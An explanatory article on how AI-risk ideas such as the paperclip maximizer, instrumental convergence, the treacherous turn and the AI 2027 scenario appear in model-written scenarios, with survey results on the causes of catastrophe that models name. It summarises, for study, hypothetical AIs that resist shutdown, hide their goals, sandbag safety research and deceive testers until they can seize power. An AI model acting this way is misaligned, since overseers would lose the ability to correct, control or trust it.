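# AI-risk community ideas in scenarios written by language models

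## What is the AI-risk canon, and how can an echo of it be recognised?

The AI-risk canon is a stock of arguments, thought experiments and storylines about dangerous advanced AI that a small community of philosophers, programmers and bloggers built up from about 2000 on. Its best-known item is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which people tell a very capable AI to make paperclips and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. When people ask a language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words come next, what advanced AI might do to the world, it usually produces a scenario, which describes one way the future could unfold but need not be a prediction. Such a scenario may draw on the canon.

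An echo is a name, storyline or unstated assumption in a model's output that comes from the canon. Recognising one takes some knowledge of the canon. It also takes caution, because several of the canon's ideas are older than the AI-risk community, and others are easy to come up with independently.

Much of the community gathered around LessWrong, a discussion site founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. Its members often call themselves rationalists. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The community's main worry, that AI could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, is one of several accounts of the danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sets it beside the views of accelerationists, who want AI development unrestrained,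 and critical scholars, who point to present-day surveillance, bias and labour exploitation.

### The ideas and their first statements

The oldest part of the canon predates the community by decades. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not assume that the machine is hostile, and he was hopeful about building one, writing that human survival depended on doing so early.

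Researchers still study intelligence explosions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common model, dA/dt = kA^r, in which an AI system's capability, A, affects how fast it improves. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, which means capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects that literally, and Ord shows that even the mathematical version is harder to get than the standard equation suggests, because the time one generation of AI needs to produce the next would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Other equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, give faster than exponential growth without an asymptote.

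Good explained how machines might become very capable but left open what they would then do. Bostrom (2003) addressed that second question in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and that its sole goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team builds such a machine by accident, through a mistake in its goal system, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also claimed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, that the first superintelligence might have no rival, and that it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Later writers kept these claims. He also listed a danger that involves no runaway machine, a superintelligence that serves only the people who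 built it, but the paperclips became far better known.

Why a machine with a harmless goal should do harm was the subject of Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the short version in a ten-minute talk about a chess-playing robot, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The argument runs in steps:

1. An intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
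2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has reason to remove its inconsistencies, until it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is.
3. If that function changed, the system's future versions would work for something else, so it guards the function against change.
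4. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so it resists being switched off.
5. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them, whoever gets hurt.

The result, in Omohundro's words, would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom credited Omohundro in a footnote but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that many people file tax returns as a means to other ends, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He also added a qualification that matters for spotting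 echoes, which is that software can copy itself, so a software agent may care little about the survival of any one copy, provided that something keeps pursuing its goal.

Two years later, Bostrom (2014) described the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*: an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. He imagined a research team that tests its AI in a closed environment, sees it behave better as it grows smarter, takes this as proof of safety and lets it out. The AI need not have planned this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it does so by being useful and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides this discovery until nobody can stop it.

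### From LessWrong to *AI 2027*

These writers read and cited one another, which is part of what makes their work a canon. Yudkowsky took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need. Bostrom's 2003 paper took the word "friendliness" from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph from 1965. Ideas also spread less formally. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public to the extropians mailing list, which technology enthusiasts started in 1991.

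LessWrong gave the ideas fixed names and reference entries. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* includes variations in which an AI with the goal of solving a famous mathematical problem might convert all available matter into processors, and one with the goal of maximising smiles might rearrange every human face. The wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains how Omohundro's drives became Bostrom's instrumental convergence. The same few ideas can therefore appear many times, in slightly different words, in what a person reads or a model is trained on.

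The best-known recent descendant of the canon is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month narrative scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025 as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and Thomas Larsen at MIRI. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, a hopeful "slowdown" and a "race".

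In the race ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. One system, Agent-4, ends up with aims that differ from the company's written rules, and hides this. Its predecessor, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. The company's human safety researchers circulate a memo warning about the system, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By 2029 the American and Chinese systems have struck a deal with each other at humanity's expense, and their joint successor delays its betrayal because waiting improves its chances.

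*AI 2027* also differs from the older material. Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting habits instead of the paperclip maximizer's single goal, and it stays in its data centre because escaping would risk discovery. A follow-up from January 2026, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, replaces the single dominant company with three that are nearly tied. Because the canon is still changing, an old version of it can appear in a model's output after its own writers have changed their ideas.

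### The standard plot

Together, these ideas form a story with a fixed order of events. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents it as a diagram, based on published work by Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others. The story has five steps. First, people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself. A takeoff follows, with each system more intelligent than the last. The takeoff produces superintelligence. The superintelligence then gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely. Finally, it uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

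Barrett and Baum's diagram is a fault tree, a tool that engineers use for nuclear plants. It works backwards from a disaster to the conditions that must all hold for it to happen. Here there are six conditions: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the seed AI, containment fails, humans fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but a well-told story can hide the fact that all six together may be unlikely even if each is likely. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold only about 26% of the time.

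None of the five steps includes deception. The treacherous turn adds it, and has become central to the plot in *AI 2027*.

| Stage of the plot | Barrett and Baum | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | People build a seed AI that can improve itself | OpenBrain uses its AI systems for AI research |
| Rapid takeoff | Each new system is more intelligent, up to superintelligence | Agent-4 achieves a year of algorithmic progress every week |
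| Hidden goals | No separate step; unsafe goals come in as a condition | Agent-4 secretly works on a successor loyal to itself |
| Decisive advantage | The superintelligence can dominate the world | AI systems steer government, the armed forces and industry |
| Catastrophe | Human extinction or a comparable disaster | Humans can no longer resist, and betrayal is a matter of timing |

### How a model comes to know any of this

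Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a neural network over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the one that actually came next gets a higher probability. In an example from *AI 2027*, the network outputs "you" after "Pleased to meet". By the end of this stage the network has stored a great deal of knowledge and can write in the manner of many different authors. In post-training, developers train it further to respond to instructions, which turns it into an assistant with a fairly steady manner. Most of the canon is on public websites, so pretraining text very probably includes it, along with film plots, newspaper columns and other writing about AI. Post-training can then shift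 the default, meaning what the model most often produces when a request does not specify the content.

### Three levels of echo

The easiest echo to find is a borrowed name, as when a model writing a scenario about a factory warns that the scheduling system "could become a paperclip maximizer". A keyword search will find such names, and a phrase as odd as "treacherous turn" has few other likely sources. But a name shows only that the model has connected the request with the canon, and the sentence containing it may reject the idea.

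A scenario can borrow a storyline's sequence of events without its vocabulary. For example, a hospital AI passes every safety review for six years, gains control of the regional power grid, and locks out its operators the same night. This plot follows Bostrom's passage closely but uses no term from the canon. Finding such cases takes a human reader or a second model with a written description of what to look for, and two careful readers may disagree.

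A borrowed assumption is an idea from the canon that the scenario takes for granted. For example, a user asks about a world with thousands of AI products from competing firms, and the model writes about "the AI", a single agent with one fixed goal. This counts as an echo even if nothing dramatic happens in the scenario.

The canon pictures AI as a single agent with a fixed goal, but the picture's original author, Bostrom, made it conditional. He argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would keep its goal if it had a "clearly identified top goal". He conceded that humans may have no such goal and recommended that designers build one in, so what became a general picture of AI was partly a design proposal. The canon has other premises that are easy to miss. Barrett and Baum chose not to count humanity's loss of control over its own destiny as a catastrophe in itself. They called the choice contestable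 and explained that it is effectively made in much discussion of superintelligence. A scenario that treats extinction as the only real disaster and passes quickly over the loss of control may have inherited that premise.

### Why attribution is hard

The idea of self-preserving, rebellious machines is much older than LessWrong. Muehlhauser compiled a timeline that starts in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler called for war to the death against machines before they could supplant us. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one of these improves itself and takes over the planet. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is the most awkward case for anyone counting echoes, because it contains nearly the whole standard plot 37 years before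 Bostrom published the term "treacherous turn". Its program learns to make itself more intelligent, starts to protect itself and gather resources, fakes its own death, grows in secret and later turns on people. Muehlhauser was looking for precursors and labelled what he found with the canon's own vocabulary. One commenter accused him of cherry-picking, but the events of the novel do not depend on his labels.

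Some surface features help to separate the two traditions. Fiction has long dominated thinking about AI futures, as Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, and it is under pressure to give AI a body because audiences follow a robot more easily than an algorithm. A scenario full of androids therefore probably owes more to film than to Bostrom. The absence of robots is weaker evidence, because the fictional AIs Colossus and P-1 have no robot bodies. A story about disembodied software could come from a novel as easily as from a philosophy paper.

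A model could also arrive at a self-protecting AI by reasoning. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, you should try not to be turned off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument. A system that can do undergraduate mathematics can presumably manage it too, even with no memory of Omohundro. But the argument depends on the premise that the machine has a goal and nothing else matters to it, and resistance to shutdown follows almost immediately from that premise. When a scenario contains a self-protecting AI, the sentence that gave the AI its single goal, and whether the user or the model supplied it, are therefore often more telling than the self-protection itself.

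The news is now another source of these ideas. Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI design and build its own successor. A scenario from 2026 in which AI speeds up AI research may therefore reflect company announcements. Ten years earlier, the same scenario would have been much clearer evidence of influence from Good and his readers.

Stronger evidence comes from details that the other sources seldom supply. Film robots fight for their own lives, whereas in *AI 2027* individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, because it happens all the time, while the collective works to preserve itself and expand its influence. This dramatizes Bostrom's 2012 qualification about copies. If a model, without prompting, writes an AI that accepts deletion because its replacement will pursue the same goal, the canon is a better explanation than Hollywood, though the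 model could also have reached the idea through careful reasoning. Such details are rare, and most scenarios will have only a familiar plot that could have come from several sources. Researchers who count borrowed names will therefore tend to miss echoes, but if they count borrowed storylines instead, they will tend to include stories that the canon did not influence.

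## What do models name as the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe?

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models from 33 developers a list of four causes and recorded which one each model picked as most likely. This is simpler than deciding whether a storyline came from the canon, which takes judgement. Nearly all the models picked loss of control, meaning a future in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Of the four causes, it is the closest to the canon.

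### What Kauk asked

Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena in Germany, asked models for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk took this main question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model had to give the probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely primary cause from a list of four, and an explanation of up to 150 words. Kauk used one English prompt but shuffled the four causes on every call, so a habit of picking the first option cannot explain the result.

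The models had no web access and no system prompt, the standing instructions that a business usually places ahead of a user's message. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, which controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Kauk made the 3,330 calls on 6 November 2026, at a cost of about $35. The test left out specialised models, including 14 for roleplay or creative writing, which some people would choose for writing scenarios.

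### The answers

| Cause | Examples in the prompt | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control ("rogue AI") | Flawed goals pursued to extremes, drifting goals, power-seeking, deception | 88% |
| AI race | Autonomous weapons, companies that put profit before safety, evolutionary pressure among AIs | 10% |
| Organisational failure | Accidents, leaked or stolen AIs, suppressed internal warnings | 1% |
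| Malicious use | Bioterrorism, deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda and surveillance | 0% |

These shares are for the models' default settings, and the 0% is rounded. At those settings, 221 of the 241 models chose loss of control in most of their runs. In 72% of combinations of model and reasoning setting, every run gave the same cause. If every run had an 88% chance of producing "rogue AI", only about 53% of the combinations would have produced it in all five runs. Many models therefore give this answer almost every time, while a minority vary between runs or usually give another.

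The probabilities were also close together, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human answers to the same question are much more scattered. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Human answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band.

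A little of the difference in spread arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Correcting roughly for this with Kauk's reliability figures would raise the models' standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 4.6 to about 5.8 percentage points. The researchers' standard deviation was 23, which is still about four times as large.

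Newer models agreed more closely in their probability estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date, though the newer models' estimates were no higher on average. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data, including published estimates, or may have gone through similar post-training. Kauk reports no such trend in the causes the models named.

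More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Price is a rough stand-in for ability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but the rise could also reflect differences in how developers train their flagship products. Extra reasoning barely changed the estimate, although the maximum setting raised the top of the interval by 2.7 points. This stability could mean that the models were repeating a familiar figure, or that they had good grounds for their first answers.

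### How concentrated is an 88% share?

The four shares can be reduced to one number, the effective number of causes. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.88² + 0.10² + 0.01² + 0²) ≈ 1.3

Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament while giving small parties less weight than large ones. The result would be 4 if the models had spread their answers evenly across the four options, and 1 if they had all chosen the same cause. It was 1.3, so a large majority of the answers named the same cause.

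But the number describes only first choices. Suppose every model thought loss of control was 40% likely to be the main cause, an AI race 30%, organisational failure 20% and malicious use 10%. Each model's own view would have an effective number of 3.3, but all of them would name loss of control if they had to choose one cause, so the effective number for the group would be 1. Kauk did not ask the models to divide probability among the causes, so the results don't show whether the models see only one danger or see four and agree on which is slightly more likely than the rest.

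The number also depends on how finely the answer options are divided. The "rogue AI" option combines flawed goals taken to extremes, drifting goals, power-seeking and deception. If Kauk had listed these four mechanisms separately and the 88% had split evenly among them, the same opinions would have produced an effective number of 4.9 out of 7.

### Where the menu came from

Kauk took the four causes, in shortened form, from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a report from the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The report's chapter on rogue AIs contains a good deal of the canon, including an argument for instrumental convergence and a short story titled "Treacherous Turn". Kauk's prompt includes some of these ideas. It describes rogue AI as the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans"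 and mentions AIs that only appear to be under control.

A model that picks this option therefore didn't come up with the canon's ideas on its own, because the user supplied them. Its answer is poor evidence of the borrowed names and storylines discussed in the previous section, but better evidence of how it ranks the four causes. The prompt described the other three at similar length and in random order, and the models still chose this one.

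The ranking is striking because Hendrycks and colleagues treat rogue AI as the least established of their four causes, with mechanisms "more speculative" than the persistent threats in their earlier chapters, such as malicious people. The models could still be right, since a speculative mechanism could be the most likely route to something as extreme as extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues also call loss of control a common and serious concern.

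A bigger difficulty is that the four causes overlap. An AI race gives someone a reason to deploy an unsafe system, and rogue AI describes what the system then does. A reader of the race ending of *AI 2027* could blame the competition with China, the company's oversight committee or Agent-4 itself. The Center for AI Safety's own stories also combine causes. In one, a company overrules its chief risk officer and terrorists later use its model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The Center lists this story under organisational risks, although malicious people do the damage.

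*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition can occur together and influence one another, and that competitive pressure can weaken the safeguards against the other three. Kauk acknowledges in the prompt that causes can interact, and asks for the most important driver. But "driver" could mean either the first cause or the final one. A model that interprets it as the final cause will tend to choose rogue AI, even if it would write a scenario in which the competitive race matters just as much.

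Other researchers have listed the risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several lists and finds the categories "fairly subjective". One divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and another separates a decisive catastrophe from one that accumulates. In Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert called it a misconception that catastrophic risk stems from rogue AI, and pointed instead to harms that build up, such as fake news, inequality and military confrontation. Parts of that answer would fit under "AI race" and "malicious use" in Kauk's list, but the idea of gradual accumulation would be lost because the list has no option for slow social damage and no "other".

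### A question that leans towards loss of control

The wording of the main question favors loss of control as an answer. The question is about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "disempowerment" means nearly the same thing as losing control. A terrorist with an engineered virus could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing either outcome. A model might therefore choose loss of control because it fits the question best, regardless of what it had learned from the canon.

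Grace and colleagues asked another group of 661 researchers for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to the same outcome. The median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, which didn't specify a cause. The mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. The 2022 round of the survey produced the same two medians.

Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The narrower question probably drew higher figures because naming the cause made it easier to imagine. Still, if the researchers had mainly been thinking of bioterrorism or war when they answered the general question, they should have given much lower figures for the narrower one. This suggests that many human experts, like the models,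 interpret a question about extinction from AI as a question about loss of control. Some of the models' 88% may therefore reflect an ordinary reading of the wording.

### How people answer similar questions

Kauk compared the models' probabilities with those of human researchers but had no human answers to the question about causes. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, posted on LessWrong, is the closest substitute. In it, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The definition of existential catastrophe included humanity surviving but falling permanently short of its potential. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

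Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI systems gaining control of the future, abruptly or by gradually eroding human influence. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. The rest went to misuse, war and "other". The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined war as a conflict between humans that developments in AI make worse. Kauk's menu has no separate option for such a war, but automated warfare appears under "AI race".

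The models' 88% and the researchers' median of 50% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the models are more committed to the canon's story than the people who work on it. A median of 50% means that at least half of the researchers gave the takeover scenarios a probability of 50% or more, and these researchers would presumably have picked "rogue AI" from Kauk's menu. Many of the others might have picked it too, since they had split their remaining probability among several alternatives. If the researchers had been forced to choose one cause, the share picking "rogue AI" could have been anywhere from a bare majority to something near the models' figure.

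The survey does show that people close to the canon keep other possibilities open, which a single choice would hide. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the scenario most associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* separately estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at about 12% and attributes only half of that to loss of control.

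The models almost never chose malicious use, but national security practitioners often name it when asked a broader question about threats. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners, and 72% put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. Only 39% chose the gradual handing over of human agency to AI. Yet the same people gave a median probability of 33% to AI operating outside human control within ten years, and most put the probability of AI-driven extinction within fifty years below 1%. Many of them evidently do not think losing control would lead to extinction, whereas in the canon's standard plot extinction soon follows loss of control.

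Many AI researchers also worry about misuse. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The spread of false information ranked highest, at 86%. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 11% of researchers named malicious use as their greatest worry and 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence.

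The answer also depends on the size of the disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so these results cannot be matched to Kauk's four causes.

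The expected causes change again when the threshold is lower still. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The causes its forecasters most often expected were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

None of these groups was asked Kauk's exact question, so their answers cannot show that the models chose wrongly. But they do limit how widely the 88% figure applies. It describes the models' first choice of cause for the end of human power or human life, so it does not cover scenarios about a million deaths, a wrecked power grid or a captured election.

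### What the explanations can add

Kauk searched the explanations for words such as "survey", "expert", "researcher" and "forecaster" and found at least one in 18% of them. Some models, then, justify their answers by pointing to human opinion, which is a reason not to treat those answers as independent judgements. The count is approximate because it would include an explanation that mentioned researchers working on safety but miss one that repeated a survey's figure without mentioning the survey.

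The explanations are also limited as evidence of why a model chose a cause, because the prompt asked for the cause first and the explanation last. A language model produces text in order, so the explanation justifies a choice the model has already written down. At the higher reasoning settings, a model may have worked out its reasons before answering, but Kauk did not analyse that reasoning text.

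Kauk's paper does not count how often the explanations use the canon's vocabulary, but other researchers could, because the raw explanations are public. Good search terms would be ones that don't appear in the prompt, such as "paperclip" and "instrumental convergence". A model could have copied "deception" or "power-seeking" from the prompt, which contains both ideas. Researchers could also search for plot details, such as the central one in the treacherous turn, where the AI waits until it is strong enough to win. The prompt mentions AIs that only seem to be under control, but it leaves out the waiting.

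## Does the default change with the wording of the request?

The default seems to change a lot. Kauk asked about extinction and offered loss of control as one of four causes, and 88% of the answers were loss of control. Other researchers used requests that mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. In the futures and harms the models described, AI mostly did people's jobs, gave them advice or invaded their privacy, and it seldom took over. But these researchers used older models and set different tasks, so wording is only one possible reason for the difference.

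### Futures for 2050

The most open-ended request comes from *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), a master's thesis in the study of religion at the University of Turku in Finland. Lantta wanted to know what place chatbots give to religion in the future, but asked them about the future in general. The prompt, which mentions neither AI nor danger, was "Describe a possible future in 2050", or the same sentence with "probable" or "preferable" in place of "possible".

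Lantta ran the prompts on 22 January 2025 with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. At first Lantta started a new conversation for every request, but the futures were too similar to be worth comparing. Lantta therefore asked for four futures in each conversation, one at a time. This produced 108 texts, 36 for each adjective, most of them bullet-point lists of 200 to 800 words.

Technology runs through nearly all of them. In 87 of the 108, or 81%, Lantta found some version of the idea that technology should serve people, often in a bullet point about "ethical AI" that works under strict rules. Three of the futures appear in full in the thesis, and AI has a different role in each:

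- In ChatGPT's probable future, AI does most labour-intensive and creative work, a few technology companies dominate the economy, and blocs led by "AI-superpowers" compete in a new cold war.
- In Gemini's possible future, AI runs on computers made of organic material and helps people understand the natural world.
- In DeepSeek's preferable future, AI supplies data for democratic decisions while "humans retain ultimate control".

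No AI in these three texts improves itself, hides its aims or seizes power. DeepSeek's remark about control might show a slight influence from AI-risk writing, since it responds to a concern that appears nowhere else in the text. It could just as easily come from ordinary policy documents, which often call for human oversight.

Canon ideas were also rare in the full set. Lantta found transhumanist ideas, which involve using technology to overcome human limits, in 67 of the 108 futures (62%), but that count also includes longer lives, enhanced bodies, digital afterlives and space colonies, not just superintelligent machines. Space colonies came up most often. Lantta was surprised that conscious or superintelligent AI appeared in "very few" of the futures, but gives no exact number.

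The rarity is more striking because three-quarters of the texts Lantta collected were responses to a request for "another" future, which pushes a model away from its first idea. If superintelligence had been a close second choice, it should have appeared in these follow-ups. The models also wrote fluently about transhumanism, which shares writers with the AI-risk canon, including Bostrom. They seem to have used the hopeful parts of that literature much more than the fearful parts.

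### What one adjective changed

The three prompts differ by a single word, so comparing them is a small test of the effect of wording. The table shows how many futures, out of 36, contained each theme.

| Theme | "Possible" | "Probable" | "Preferable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that serves people | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| Transhumanist ideas | 25 | 24 | 18 |
| Mindfulness and holistic health | 14 | 11 | 23 |
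| Reverence for nature | 11 | 5 | 22 |

Reverence for nature appeared more than four times as often in preferable futures as in probable ones. Transhumanist ideas appeared less often in preferable futures, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A chi-square test estimates that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 18% of the time for transhumanist ideas and about 0.01% of the time for reverence for nature. Both figures treat the 36 texts as independent, but each conversation produced four of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

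The adjective also affected the mood. Most of the futures were hopeful under all three prompts, but the "probable" set contained the most dystopias. In the two dark passages that Lantta quotes, the trouble comes from globalisation, corporate dominance, mass displacement and rapid technological change. In one of them, AI contributes by leaving people without a sense of purpose, not through a treacherous turn.

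Lantta did not ask for undesirable futures. Asking for the worst plausible outcome might have produced far more of the AI-risk community's ideas, and people who write risk scenarios often ask for that.

### A calm default in fiction

The largest collection of model-written stories here suggests that asking for fiction does not make a dangerous machine more likely, even though a story needs some kind of conflict. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini write 11,850 stories from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The model wrote 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities and 50 with no nationality given.

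The same plot kept recurring. Someone lives in a small town or returns to it from the city, learns that the community is losing its traditions, and solves the problem by organising a festival or something similar. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and trains are the most prominent technology in them. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines".

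The prompt mentioned neither AI nor the future, so the absence of paperclip maximizers means little. It is more relevant that this model avoided serious conflict even when the setting made it likely. In one Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men near an olive grove, and the village responds with peaceful marches, tree planting and a festival. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that the blandness comes partly from averaging over the training text and partly from the filtering and later training that developers use to remove harmful content. If that is right, models will tend to avoid catastrophe in their stories unless something in the request overcomes that tendency.

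Changing the nationality in the request changed the scenery much more than the plot. Stories for Norway had fjords and stories for Palestine had olive trees, but they usually still included a community event. Similarly, someone who wants a different AI scenario might move the story from a hospital to a bank and still get the same sequence of events.

Rettberg and Wigers based this finding on reading a portion of the 11,850 stories and did not classify every plot. They read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many other countries, where they usually found little new after the first ten stories. The finding also covers only one model, and a larger one might vary its plots more.

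### Harms from a particular system

A request can also describe one product and ask what might go wrong with it. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested such requests on GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone could download. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method clearly shows how a request can steer an answer.

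Allaham and Diakopoulos started with 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries. They used GPT-3.5 to extract the harms that each article mentioned and write a neutral description of the technology. They set aside 514 pairs of descriptions and harms for testing, gave each description to GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and asked for a single negative impact in one sentence. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B, training them further on about 32,000 pairs from the news. They then sorted all the harms into ten categories derived from the news articles. The table shows the percentage of each source's harms that fell into seven of these categories.

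| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Economic impacts | 9.9 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| AI governance | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| AI-generated content | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
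| Autonomous system safety | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

GPT-4 never named a harm from AI-generated content, such as fake images that hamper police work, or from autonomous systems, such as crashes by self-driving cars. It named a problem with AI governance, such as decisions that nobody can explain or answer for, only 4 times in 514 answers, compared with 37 times in the news. Mistral-7B-Instruct never named a harm from AI-generated content or a problem with AI governance. The fine-tuned models named harms in all ten categories.

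The comparison favours the fine-tuned models, because the categories came from the same body of news they were trained on. These models were also less reliable than GPT-4. About 15% of the sentences from GPT-3 and 9% of those from Mistral-7B did not describe a harm, whereas every sentence from GPT-4 did. Because the prompt asked for only one harm, a model that always ranked governance second would have scored zero for it. Kauk's forced choice of a single cause has the same weakness.

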